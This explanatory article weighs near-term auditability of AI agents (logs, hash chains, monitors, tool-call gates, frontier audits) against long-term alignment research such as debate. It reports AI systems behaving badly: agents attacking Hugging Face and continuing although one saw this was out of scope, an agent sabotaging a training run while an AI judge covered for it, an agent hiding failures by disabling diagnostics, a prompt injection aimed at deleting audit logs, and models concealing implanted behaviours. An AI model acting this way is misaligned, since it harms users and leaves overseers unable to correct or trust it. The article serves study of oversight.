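# Near-term auditability of AI systems or long-term alignment research: how the two are weighed

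## What auditability work and long-term alignment research are

AI safety is research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Two lines of work within it often appear as rivals. Auditability work is near-term research and engineering on logging, monitoring and auditing AI systems and the companies that develop them, so that other people can establish what a system did. Long-term alignment research looks for ways to make future systems, far more capable than today's, reliably do what people intend. Researchers, companies and funders have to decide how much effort to give each, and they disagree about which should come first.

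Much of the discussion now concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, for example by sending messages, running code or changing files. Most agents run on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. An agent's bad decision can take effect before anyone has seen it, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

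*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. An auditor would want to know what happened, whether the agent broke company policy, and who or what was responsible. An alignment researcher would want to know why the agent wrote an email that nobody at the company intended, and how to train a system to avoid such mistakes even in work that no employee could check.

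### Four things that "auditing AI" can mean

Strictly speaking, an audit is an examination of a system, model or developer against stated rules or claims, often by an outside party. In discussions of AI, people use the word more broadly, for four activities.

Keeping action logs is the most basic kind of auditability work. An action log is a stored record of what an agent did, including its inputs, tool calls, approvals and results. Its value depends on its detail. If the log shows that the agent queried the customer database but omits the query and the data returned, an investigator cannot reconstruct what happened. Nian and colleagues also imagine that the agent first tried to send a different email, was blocked by a policy, rewrote the text and obtained human approval on the second attempt. An investigator who sees only the final message cannot tell whether the email was routine or an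 attempt to get around the policy. Somebody might also alter the log afterwards, so engineers try to make it tamper-evident, meaning that a checker can detect any later change. One method gives each entry a short code that depends on the entries before it, so changing an entry invalidates the codes that follow.

Monitoring means checking a system's actions or reasoning while it runs, so that someone can step in. A monitor, which may be a person or another AI model, could have held the email back. Some monitors read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), meaningful human oversight requires the ability to watch agents in real time and override them where necessary, though this is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and scale. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term more broadly.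 Its "post-deployment monitoring" covers everything from incident monitoring to field studies, much of which comes too late to stop a particular action. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe auditing itself as continuous monitoring, in which auditors estimate the risk that a system in use has drifted outside set limits on fairness, safety or legality.

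A different activity is to examine a model for hidden or unintended behaviours, whatever it has done in use so far. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) call this alignment auditing in *AuditBench*. To compare auditing methods, they trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them further not to confess when asked. An automated investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at what was wrong with it. Such an auditor would care less about the one leaked email than about whether the model generally tends to disclose private data, perhaps only in circumstances that ordinary testing misses.

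Auditors can also examine a developer's safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information verify frontier developers' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, and the paper includes systems up to a year behind the best. Such an audit covers things that no agent's log contains: how a company uses a model internally before release, how well it guards the model against theft, and how its managers decide that a system is safe enough to sell. If the maker of the email agent had promised customers that the agent never discloses personal data without approval, the auditor would test that promise and ask what evidence the company had for it at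 the time.

Auditors' access varies as much as what they audit. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams can usually inspect training data and the model's internals, contracted outsiders and regulators see part of this, and independent researchers and users can mostly only try inputs and look at outputs. Access does not settle every dispute, because two sides can reach opposite verdicts if they have not first agreed on which rule to apply. This happened with COMPAS, a tool American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica concluded that its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool satisfied another definition of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same risk in every group.

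### Goal, property and process

Three similar terms have different meanings in this literature. Nian and colleagues treat accountability as the goal, auditability as the property of a system that makes the goal reachable, and auditing as the process by which people reach it.

An agent system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for others to establish what it did, whether that broke a rule and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues divide this property into five conditions, one of which is that the record contains enough information to determine whether the rule was broken. If company policy requires human approval before an agent emails customer data, but the log has no field for approvals, even a better auditor could not tell whether the agent complied, however many other events the log contains.

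Nian and colleagues say that accountability is achieved when an auditor can determine compliance and assign responsibility. In everyday use, accountability also requires a person or organisation to answer for the breach. Good records make that possible, but somebody with authority, such as a court, a regulator or a customer with a contract, still has to act on them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that accountability proposals aim primarily at justice for people whom AI systems have harmed, although they may also reduce harm. A comparison based only on future harm prevented will therefore leave out part of the purpose of auditability work.

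### Alignment, and what makes some of it long-term

Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its designers or users intend. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the concern at least to 1960, when Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned people to be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Intention is only one possible target, which the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes from instructions, preferences, interests and values. These can differ even in the email task, where the employee's instruction may have been to answer a question fully, while the intention was to answer it without exposing anyone else's data. Großmann thinks "human values" are too varied and changeable to define a single target, though he accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under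 restricted conditions.

A bad outcome does not prove misalignment. Großmann points out that an aligned system may cause harm by accident or through effects outside the model, and that a misaligned one may happen to cause none. The leak might have come from a database that wrongly labelled private records as public. Auditors could trace that error without learning anything about the model's aims. Conversely, Nian and colleagues note that even a perfectly aligned model remains unauditable inside a system that keeps poor records.

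Much alignment work concerns today's models. In the best-known training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say the method is useful because people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Someone at the company can read the leaked email and see at once that it is wrong. The method becomes unreliable when nobody can tell whether the model's work is good. If an agent redesigned the company's security system in code that none of the staff could follow, their approval would show only that the work looked good to them.

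Long-term alignment research starts from that difficulty and seeks methods that will hold for systems more capable than today's, including systems whose work people cannot check directly. "Long-term" refers more to how capable these systems are than to when they arrive, which may be soon or late. A central branch is scalable oversight, which seeks ways for people to judge AI work that is too long or too difficult for them to check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions that show how the idea has shifted. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making effective use of limited human supervision. By 2022 Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that might outperform people on most of the relevant skills.

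Debate is one proposed method, in which one AI system defends its answer to a question while another, often a copy of it, attacks that answer. A human supervisor who could not have assessed the answer alone may still be able to tell which side won, and can use that judgment to train the system. Researchers can test such methods now through "sandwiching". They pick a subject in which the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert, have the supervisor use the method, and have the expert grade the result. They hope that a method that succeeds there will also succeed where no expert exists, but present experiments cannot confirm this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

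### Work that serves both aims

Auditability work and alignment research overlap. Großmann reports that some researchers distinguish "forward" alignment, which trains systems to behave as intended, from "backward" alignment, which evaluates and governs them afterwards. Under these definitions, much auditing is already alignment work.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is the clearest example of work that serves both auditing and alignment research. Its researchers try to describe the calculations between input and output in terms a person can understand. An auditor could use such a description to look for a fault that the model's replies conceal, and an alignment researcher could use it to predict and steer the model's behaviour in situations that no test has covered.

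Results so far are uneven. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator ordinary chat access, it identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did less well overall. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. Researchers had implanted these behaviours on purpose, so the figures are a better guide to how the tools compare than to how well they would find faults that arise on their own. Doubts about interpretability are older than these tools. In *AI safety*, a survey of publications up to 2019, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found interpretability to be the strongest near-term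 topic but questioned its long-term value, because a system might produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. They named value alignment the most important long-term subject.

### Who makes the choice

Individual researchers decide how to use their time. A doctoral student or an engineer can take on only a few projects, and skills in secure record-keeping do not automatically transfer to the theory of debate. Developers allocate staff and computing power, which they could also use to make their products more capable. They have an advantage over everyone else because they already have full access to their own models.

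Foundations divide grants, and governments divide research budgets and the attention of their specialist staff. A government can also make others pay, for instance by requiring audits from companies that want to sell to it. Brundage and colleagues ask philanthropists, governments and frontier developers to fund research that would make the most demanding audits feasible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 contributors helped prepare, is meant to inform research funding and includes both kinds of work.

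The name of the field also affects the division. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a discipline's boundaries influence who collaborates, whom policymakers regard as experts, and what the field prioritizes. Someone who defines AI safety as preventing future catastrophe has partly chosen between the two kinds of work before comparing any projects.

### The older dispute over present and future harms

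The choice grew out of a quarrel between researchers who studied the harms of existing AI, such as data privacy problems, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars, and researchers who studied the dangers of machines that might match or exceed human intelligence. Seth Baum, a participant, called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes how relations became hostile. Some presentists dismissed the futurists' worries as a distraction from real problems, and some futurists held that their problems were far more important than any present ones. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The camps also misread each other. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about superhuman AI, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with a survey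 in which experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon.

That division persists, but neither auditability nor alignment falls wholly on one side of it. Audits of frontier developers cover severe risks as well as everyday ones, and failures that alignment researchers once discussed as future possibilities now occur in existing systems. Großmann cites the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and classed it as a misalignment incident. One agent had written that the attack was "outside intended scope", noted that its peers were taking part, and carried on. An auditor would study that message as evidence of who did what, and an alignment researcher as an example of a system that recognised what people intended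 and acted otherwise.

Some people would put auditability first, some would put long-term alignment research first, and others reject the ranking and would pursue both together. They disagree on three questions. The first is whether logs, monitoring and audits will keep working as AI systems improve. Models may learn to hide their reasoning or show evaluation awareness, the ability to detect that they are being tested, which can make their behaviour in tests unrepresentative. The second is which work will produce useful results in the time available. This depends on when much more capable systems arrive and on each field's tractability, meaning how much progress a given amount of extra money or effort would bring. The third is whether the two compete for money, staff and attention, so that more of one means less of the other.

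## The case for putting auditability first

Companies already use AI agents, and when one does something wrong, the company often cannot establish what happened, let alone show an outsider. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, and they describe in detail what an auditable agent would need. The case for putting auditability first depends largely on whether engineers can meet those needs now, at a price companies will accept.

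### Five conditions for an auditable agent

An auditor who examines one run of an agent should be able to establish five things: which action is in question, in what context the agent took it, whether the action complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Nian and colleagues attach a condition to each, and a system can meet any four while failing the fifth.

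In the example of the agent that emailed out customer data, suppose five actions matter to company policy: the database query, the query to the outside service, the blocked first draft, the employee's approval and the final email.

An investigator has to be able to reconstruct these actions from the log. The log may omit some of them, and one that records four of the five has a coverage rate of 0.8. It may also record an action without all the details needed to reconstruct it. If those details are the tool, the inputs, the result and the time, and the log keeps only the tool and the time, its fidelity is 0.5. A log with a coverage rate of 1 and a fidelity close to 0 would be of very little use to an investigator.

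The record must also cover the whole run, including failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers between agents. Nian and colleagues count the share of phases that the record covers and separately measure how much activity is missing, because a log that covers nine phases out of ten could be missing one step or a thousand. If the email agent's log shows no blocked attempt, an auditor still cannot tell whether nothing was blocked or the system failed to record a block. They leave this problem open, though explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might solve it.

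A single omission from the log does the most damage when the auditor tries to check the policy. To apply the rule that an employee must approve any email with customer data, an auditor needs to know which tool the agent used, whether the message contained such data, whether an employee approved it, and when. If the log has no field for approvals, a run in which an employee approves the email at 10:02 and the agent sends it at 10:03 leaves the same log as a run in which the agent sends it at 10:03 without approval. Any method that uses only the log must return the same answer for both runs. Since "complied" or "violated" would be wrong for one of them, the only defensible result is "undecidable".

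Nian and colleagues state the general version as a proposition that a rule is decidable only if an auditor can recover every field the rule needs from all the relevant steps taken together. If even one of those fields is missing from every step, the rule is undecidable. They concede that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from their definition of "decidable". It matters in practice because the engineer who designs the log's format determines, before anything has gone wrong, which rules an auditor can check.

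The proposition covers only structural rules, which a machine can check from recorded fields. It doesn't cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because somebody has to interpret the text. The complaint about the leaked email may well concern a rule like that. A complete log would include the email's wording and who approved it, but a person would still have to judge whether the disclosure was improper.

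To assign responsibility for an action, an auditor needs to know the chain of people and components behind it. In the email case, the chain might run from the employee to the agent, then to an add-on for sending mail, then to the mail service. Nian and colleagues count an action as fully attributed only if the record shows the whole chain, so a log that shows it for two of the five actions scores 0.4. Links are often missing where one agent hands work to another. For example, the log may show that the second agent called a service but omit that the first agent asked it to. When several agents influence one another, the auditor may find a network of influences rather than a single chain.

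Audit evidence is of little use if someone could have rewritten it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At level 0, anyone with access can change a log entry unnoticed. At level 1, the system accepts only additions, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 links the entries in a hash chain. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let outsiders verify the log without relying on the system that produced it.

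Under this framework, an agent's run counts as auditable when it reaches a threshold on each measure. Nian and colleagues leave the thresholds to whoever deploys the agent and give no guidance on setting them, so two companies could both call their agents auditable while keeping very different records.

### How a hash chain exposes an altered entry

The linked codes in a hash chain come from a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to work through by hand, but a toy version shows the principle. It multiplies the previous code by 10, adds the number in the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new code. The chain starts from a code of 0.

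Suppose the log's three entries show that the agent read 40 customer records, put 3 customers' data into the email, and sent it to 1 recipient. The first code is 40. The second is the remainder of 403 divided by 97, which is 15. The third is the remainder of 151 divided by 97, which is 54. Later, someone changes the second entry from 3 to 0 to hide the leak.

| Entry | Original number | Original code | Number after the change | Code a checker computes |
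|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer records read | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2. Customers whose data went into the email | 3 | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| 3. Recipients of the email | 1 | 54 | 1 | 24 |

A checker who recomputes the codes gets 12 for the second entry but finds 15 in the log, so the entry and its code no longer match. If the forger also replaces 15 with 12, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the checker gets 24 instead of 54.

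The forger could also replace every later code, making the whole altered chain consistent. To catch this, the checker needs a copy of the original final code, 54, from somewhere the forger could not reach. A digital signature gives similar protection, because the forger cannot sign the new codes without the secret key, but someone who controls both the log and the key can still alter past entries and sign the new codes.

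Another weakness of the toy function is that it has only 97 possible codes, so a forger could change the 3 to 100 and still get 15. With SHA-256, no known method can find a substitute entry that produces the same code.

Even the best chain protects an entry only once the system has written it. If the agent's software records a false number, the chain preserves it. Nian and colleagues make the related point that signing an old log cannot show that nobody altered it before it was signed.

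### What tests of the tools have found

Engineers can look for gaps in an agent's code before deployment, intercept its actions while it runs, or reconstruct events afterwards. Nian and colleagues present evidence on all three approaches, and acknowledge that all of it comes from tools built by members of their own group. Yue Zhao of the University of Southern California is an author of *Auditable Agents* and of the papers on all three tools.

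*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's code and settings for security flaws before the agent is used, without running it. A scan of six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, produced 617 findings. The program classed 269 of them as critical and put 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the language model without validating it, which could let an attacker who manipulates the model run commands or extract data.

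These findings are a scanner's warnings, and many could be false alarms. When the group ran a later version of the program on another project, the AI assistant OpenClaw, it produced 680 warnings, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them as probably false. Most of the 615 reflected a deliberate feature of OpenClaw's design, so the same proportion may not apply to the six projects. The program did much better on a test set with 42 known flaws, finding 40 with 6 false alarms, but Zhang and colleagues built that test set too. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that Agent Audit found no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a tool for building agents. It attributes this to a general limit of scanning code without running it, which cannot show whether an agent would ever reach the faulty tool or whether another safeguard would stop it.

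The scan also measured security, but the claim at issue is about records. Nian and colleagues reason that a project that doesn't validate its inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. That is plausible, but nobody in this study tried to audit a run from the six projects' logs.

The evidence on interception is more direct. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) built a gate between the agent's decision to use a tool and the tool itself. The gate pauses the agent, extracts all the text from the proposed call, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes the decision to a signed hash chain.

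Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the gate added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. One call in a hundred took longer than about 23 milliseconds. A language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the difference. But the measurement comes from a local installation and excludes human review, which can take up to five minutes before the request expires.

The gate blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues assembled from known techniques, but they warn that it may miss new ones. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them ordinary database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. Real attacks are presumably rare. If one call in 10,000 were malicious, a company would see about 120 false alarms for each real attack, and the staff reviewing the alarms might start approving everything.

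Other developers report similar speeds for their own systems. According to *Governed MCP* (2026), writing a hash-chained entry takes 0.73 microseconds. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports a delay of a few milliseconds for checks against fixed rules, but that figure excludes ambiguous cases, which are sent to a language model for a decision. Recording an action and checking it against simple rules consistently takes almost no time, but judging a doubtful action takes longer, whether a model or a person does it.

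Reconstruction after the fact is the least mature of the three. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) presents a method for cases where several agents wrote a text together and the logs have disappeared. The system slightly shifts each agent's word choices according to a secret key as the agent writes. An auditor who holds the keys can later use these statistical traces to estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the auditor attributed between 82% and 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a separate test that stripped out all agent identifiers, agent attribution was only 21% to 24% accurate, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. An investigator could hardly base a finding of responsibility on accuracy that low.

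This method works only if the developer set it up in advance, because the traces have to go into the text as the agents write it. It also does not show whether anyone approved the email or which records the agent read. Nian and colleagues have not tested it against an attacker who tries to remove the traces.

Together, the studies make a good case that auditable records can be kept with acceptable overhead, but they give much weaker evidence that the records would serve their purpose. Nian and colleagues have not yet measured all five conditions on one working system and carried an audit of it through to a verdict. They also examined no commercial agents, where they think auditability probably matters most.

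### Why auditability might come first

Researchers who argue for auditability seldom rank it directly against alignment research. Nian and colleagues, for example, say that better alignment helps. But they and others give reasons to treat auditability as the more urgent need.

One reason is that AI is already doing harm. Brundage and colleagues point to false medical information, faulty code, help for cyberattackers and data theft as problems that developers have to manage today. They checked their list of risks against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found that the list covered every case involving a frontier system and serious harm. This result and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face both show that their proposals address events that have happened. The check tested their risk categories, so it does not measure how much harm occurs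 or how much of it an audit would have prevented.

Another reason to put auditability first is that companies can act on it now. A firm can install a gate like the one Yuan and colleagues built without retraining its model or waiting for a theory of how to align a more capable one. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card", a short disclosure in which a developer states what its agent records, which phases and rules the record covers, how far it traces responsibility, what protects it from alteration, and what happens if logs go missing. A developer could fill one in this week, even if some of the answers revealed shortcomings.

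Delay also leaves gaps in the record that later spending cannot fill. If nobody logs the approval of an email in October, investigators in December may find witnesses who remember it or traces elsewhere, but they will not have the original log entry. This argument supports detailed logging more strongly than other auditability work, because researchers can develop better ways to analyse a record years later, provided it contains the right fields.

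However, companies cannot simply record everything. A log of every query and result becomes a second copy of the customer database that could also leak, and it may conflict with privacy laws that require companies to keep as little personal data as possible. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, encryption and redaction, but do not show which of these would leave enough evidence for an audit.

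### Accountability that alignment cannot supply

The most principled reason for giving auditability priority is that even very good alignment would leave a gap. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) illustrates the gap with an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. The agent could make the job finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or switching off the diagnostic that detected the problem, but either change would hide evidence that the scientists need.

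A human scientist might be tempted by the same shortcut, but knows beforehand that they could lose their reputation or their access to the machine if discovered, and this affects the decision. The agent has no career to lose. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down afterwards, but these are repairs to a product, and the prospect of them does not influence the agent as the threat of dismissal influences a person. The people and organisations around the agent bear the consequences. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

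DeBardeleben largely accepts the objection that AI could be treated like an autopilot, where we hold the manufacturer and the airline responsible rather than the autopilot itself. But he worries that the threat of a lawsuit affects an agent only if the company acts on it in advance, by limiting the agent's authority, adding approval steps and keeping records that investigators can use. Otherwise, the threat has no effect until after the damage.

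Developers might instead build agents that care about consequences. DeBardeleben thinks this is possible in principle but unwise, because an agent with a strong interest in its own future might resist being shut down or conceal its mistakes to keep its privileges.

DeBardeleben proposes dividing the work so that the process that suggests an action is never its only approver and auditor. In the simulation example, one component drafts the change, and another reviews it with access to the diagnostic evidence. A gate holds sensitive changes for approval, and a separate auditor reviews many past decisions for signs that the agent is gaining authority or weakening its checks. The reviewers also need to judge independently. He cites simulated experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge that shared the objection declined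 to report it.

The argument shows convincingly that alignment and accountability are different, but it gives weaker support for putting accountability first. Neither better records nor better training gives the agent a stake in the outcome. Better records do help people hold the company to account, which is valuable, but DeBardeleben does not try to answer the empirical question of whether this prevents more harm than an equal effort on alignment. He thinks that a modest model with narrow permissions and mandatory review may be safer in practice than a stronger one with direct access and sparse logs, but he offers no measurements. He also says explicitly that autonomous systems need both alignment and accountability.

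### Outside audits of frontier developers

If accountability has to rest on companies, someone outside them must be able to check their claims. Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024, then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he said nothing forces AI companies to work with outside experts, and "they kind of write their own rules".

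AVERI's proposal, by Brundage and colleagues, covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a narrower audit can be accurate and still mislead. For example, auditors might approve the company's best-known product while a riskier model runs internally with fewer restrictions. The developer might connect a system to a new tool after the audit, so that the auditors' conclusion no longer applies to what customers are using. A company might also guard its public service well but leave the model itself easy to steal, and a thief could then run it without the safeguards.

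How much to rely on an audit depends on what the auditors could see. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are their very uncertain estimates, and the dates are their forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, plus some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
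| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, with authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
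| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that no expert has foreseen | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

Suppose a developer claims that it tested a model for dangerous hacking skills and found none. At AAL-1, auditors would run their own tests for a few weeks and otherwise mostly trust the company's account. At AAL-2, they would also repeat some of the company's tests and check whether managers followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, they would see major training runs and releases as they happened, which would make it hard for the company to hide a more dangerous version. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company is trying to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. It would require tamper-evident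 logs, like the hash chain, but across the company's entire infrastructure.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary customers, companies took part voluntarily, and evaluations usually covered a single point in time.

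The claim that the tools already exist holds only for keeping an agent's log and for a limited audit of a cooperative company. The two levels designed to deal with deliberate deception still depend on research that might fail, just as long-term alignment does. Brundage and colleagues say that even at AAL-3, the best alignment techniques may have unknown weaknesses. An auditor can confirm that a company applied a technique as promised, but cannot vouch for the technique beyond what researchers understand about it.

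Financial auditors routinely examine confidential accounts and publish conclusions that investors use, but they missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors' reliance on a few large clients for most of their income. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of a regulator letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. AVERI's proposed safeguards include rules on conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and a public body to oversee the auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. It is uncertain whether AI companies would accept such terms while audits remain voluntary.

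### Would better alignment make auditing matter less?

If researchers could make agents reliably do what people intend, there would be fewer breaches to investigate. On this view, auditing is a stopgap, and the effort spent on it would do more good in alignment research.

Nian and colleagues answer that many failures start outside the model, such as when an outside service changes its output, somebody updates an add-on, an employee approves the wrong draft, or two agents that work well alone produce a bad result together. They add that the usual way of training models to refuse harmful requests carries over poorly to agents. Whether an action is harmful often depends on whether the user authorised it, and the model may not be able to tell that from the text it sees. For example, sending a customer's address to a courier is a breach unless the customer placed an order, but the message may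 look the same in both cases.

The first part of this answer is strong, because no improvement in the model can stop an employee from approving the wrong email. The second part is weaker as a prediction. It describes the limits of current training, which alignment researchers are trying to overcome, and it relies on other papers from the same group.

Another reason to keep records even if alignment improves is that a company that believes its agents almost never break the rules needs evidence for that belief, and logs from ordinary use are among the best it could have. But auditing each agent would become less valuable if breaches became rare. The need for evidence therefore answers the objection that better alignment will make auditing unnecessary, but it isn't enough to justify giving auditing the larger share of effort today.

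### Does a log come too late?

Logging a leaked email does not retrieve it, so even a perfect record might seem little better than none when the harm can't be undone. Yuan and colleagues make the same complaint about existing logging products. In their example, an attacker hides an instruction in customer feedback, and the agent that reads it issues a database command that would delete the company's audit log. A product that only records events would note the command after the agent had tried to carry it out.

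Nian and colleagues propose a gate that both records actions and can stop them, so a company that installs it for auditing gets some prevention as well. They argue that the two functions depend on each other. Somebody will want to know why the gate blocked an action, and when a person overrides a block, the company needs to know who did it.

Records can also prevent later harm. An investigator who finds out why one email leaked can correct the fault in every agent that has it. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from aviation, where near misses often give warning of accidents. They also expect companies that know outsiders will examine the results to take more care during development. Both effects are plausible, but neither helps the first victim, and learning from accidents is a poor strategy if the first serious accident could be catastrophic.

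The gate stops only what its rules describe, and Yuan and colleagues state that it offers no protection when an agent calls a tool by another route. In the email case, a rule could hold every message containing customer data until an employee had read it. To prevent the leak, the employee would then have to recognise that this particular disclosure was wrong. It is reasonable to expect that for a short email, but not for work the employee cannot follow.

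## The case for putting long-term alignment research first

People who would put long-term alignment research first worry most about work that nobody can check, such as the security system that an agent redesigned in code none of the staff could follow. If developers train a model on people's approval of such work, they sometimes reward work that only looks good, and the model learns to produce more of it. Supporters of this research think very capable AI systems could become dangerous in this way, and that better records would not prevent it.

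Geoffrey Irving has set out this case in the most detail. He worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute before co-founding Resolution, a non-profit that studies how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported its launch in June under its original name, Sequent.

Later that month, Tom Reed interviewed Irving for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Irving compared the problem to training a program to play the board game Go. A program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns bad habits that happen to beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a stronger one. A person supervising a superhuman system would be like the weaker opponent.

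### How a debate narrows a dispute

Debate, the best-developed proposal for scalable oversight, relies on the fact that a person can often settle a small point inside an argument that is too long to check. Suppose an AI system, A, presents a 1,000-step proof, and a second system, B, says the proof contains a mistake. A has to state what it has established by step 500, and B has to say whether the mistake comes before or after that point. If B chooses the first half, A states what it has established by step 250, and B chooses again. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so after ten rounds only one is left, and the human judge checks only that step.

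Developers would train two AI systems to win a debate in which A offers a proof and B looks for mistakes to show a judge. B can lead the judge to any mistake it can find, and a valid proof contains none, so A does best by offering a valid proof. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 and proved that, under idealised conditions, it could let a judge with limited computing power settle much harder problems than the judge could solve alone.

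*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example. One AI system submits a large change to a company's software, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the calculation to show that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes a step that relies on a library, a package of ready-made functions. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can look up the version in a minute and decide who is right without understanding the rest of the code.

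### When neither side can find the mistake

All of this assumes that B can find the mistake. Beth Barnes tested that assumption at OpenAI, using people in place of AI systems. In each debate, two people argued over the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it, and one of them defended a false answer. Irving recalled in the 80,000 Hours interview that Barnes found and fixed several ways to cheat, then got stuck on one. The dishonest debater would make an argument with so many parts that neither side knew where it went wrong. The honest debater could say only that there must be a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

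Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and arithmetic provides an example. Suppose A claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to find the two factors. A divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. B knows that exactly one of these claims is false but not which one, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Even if B guessed correctly, A could divide that range again. B could show the judge the quick test instead, but a dispute over a company's software may have no such shortcut.

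Brown-Cohen and other researchers published an earlier attempt to solve the problem in 2024, which dropped the narrowing down. A had to write out its whole argument in a form that a person could judge. For the software change, that would mean documentation complete enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance, which would lose much of the labour saving that debate was supposed to provide.

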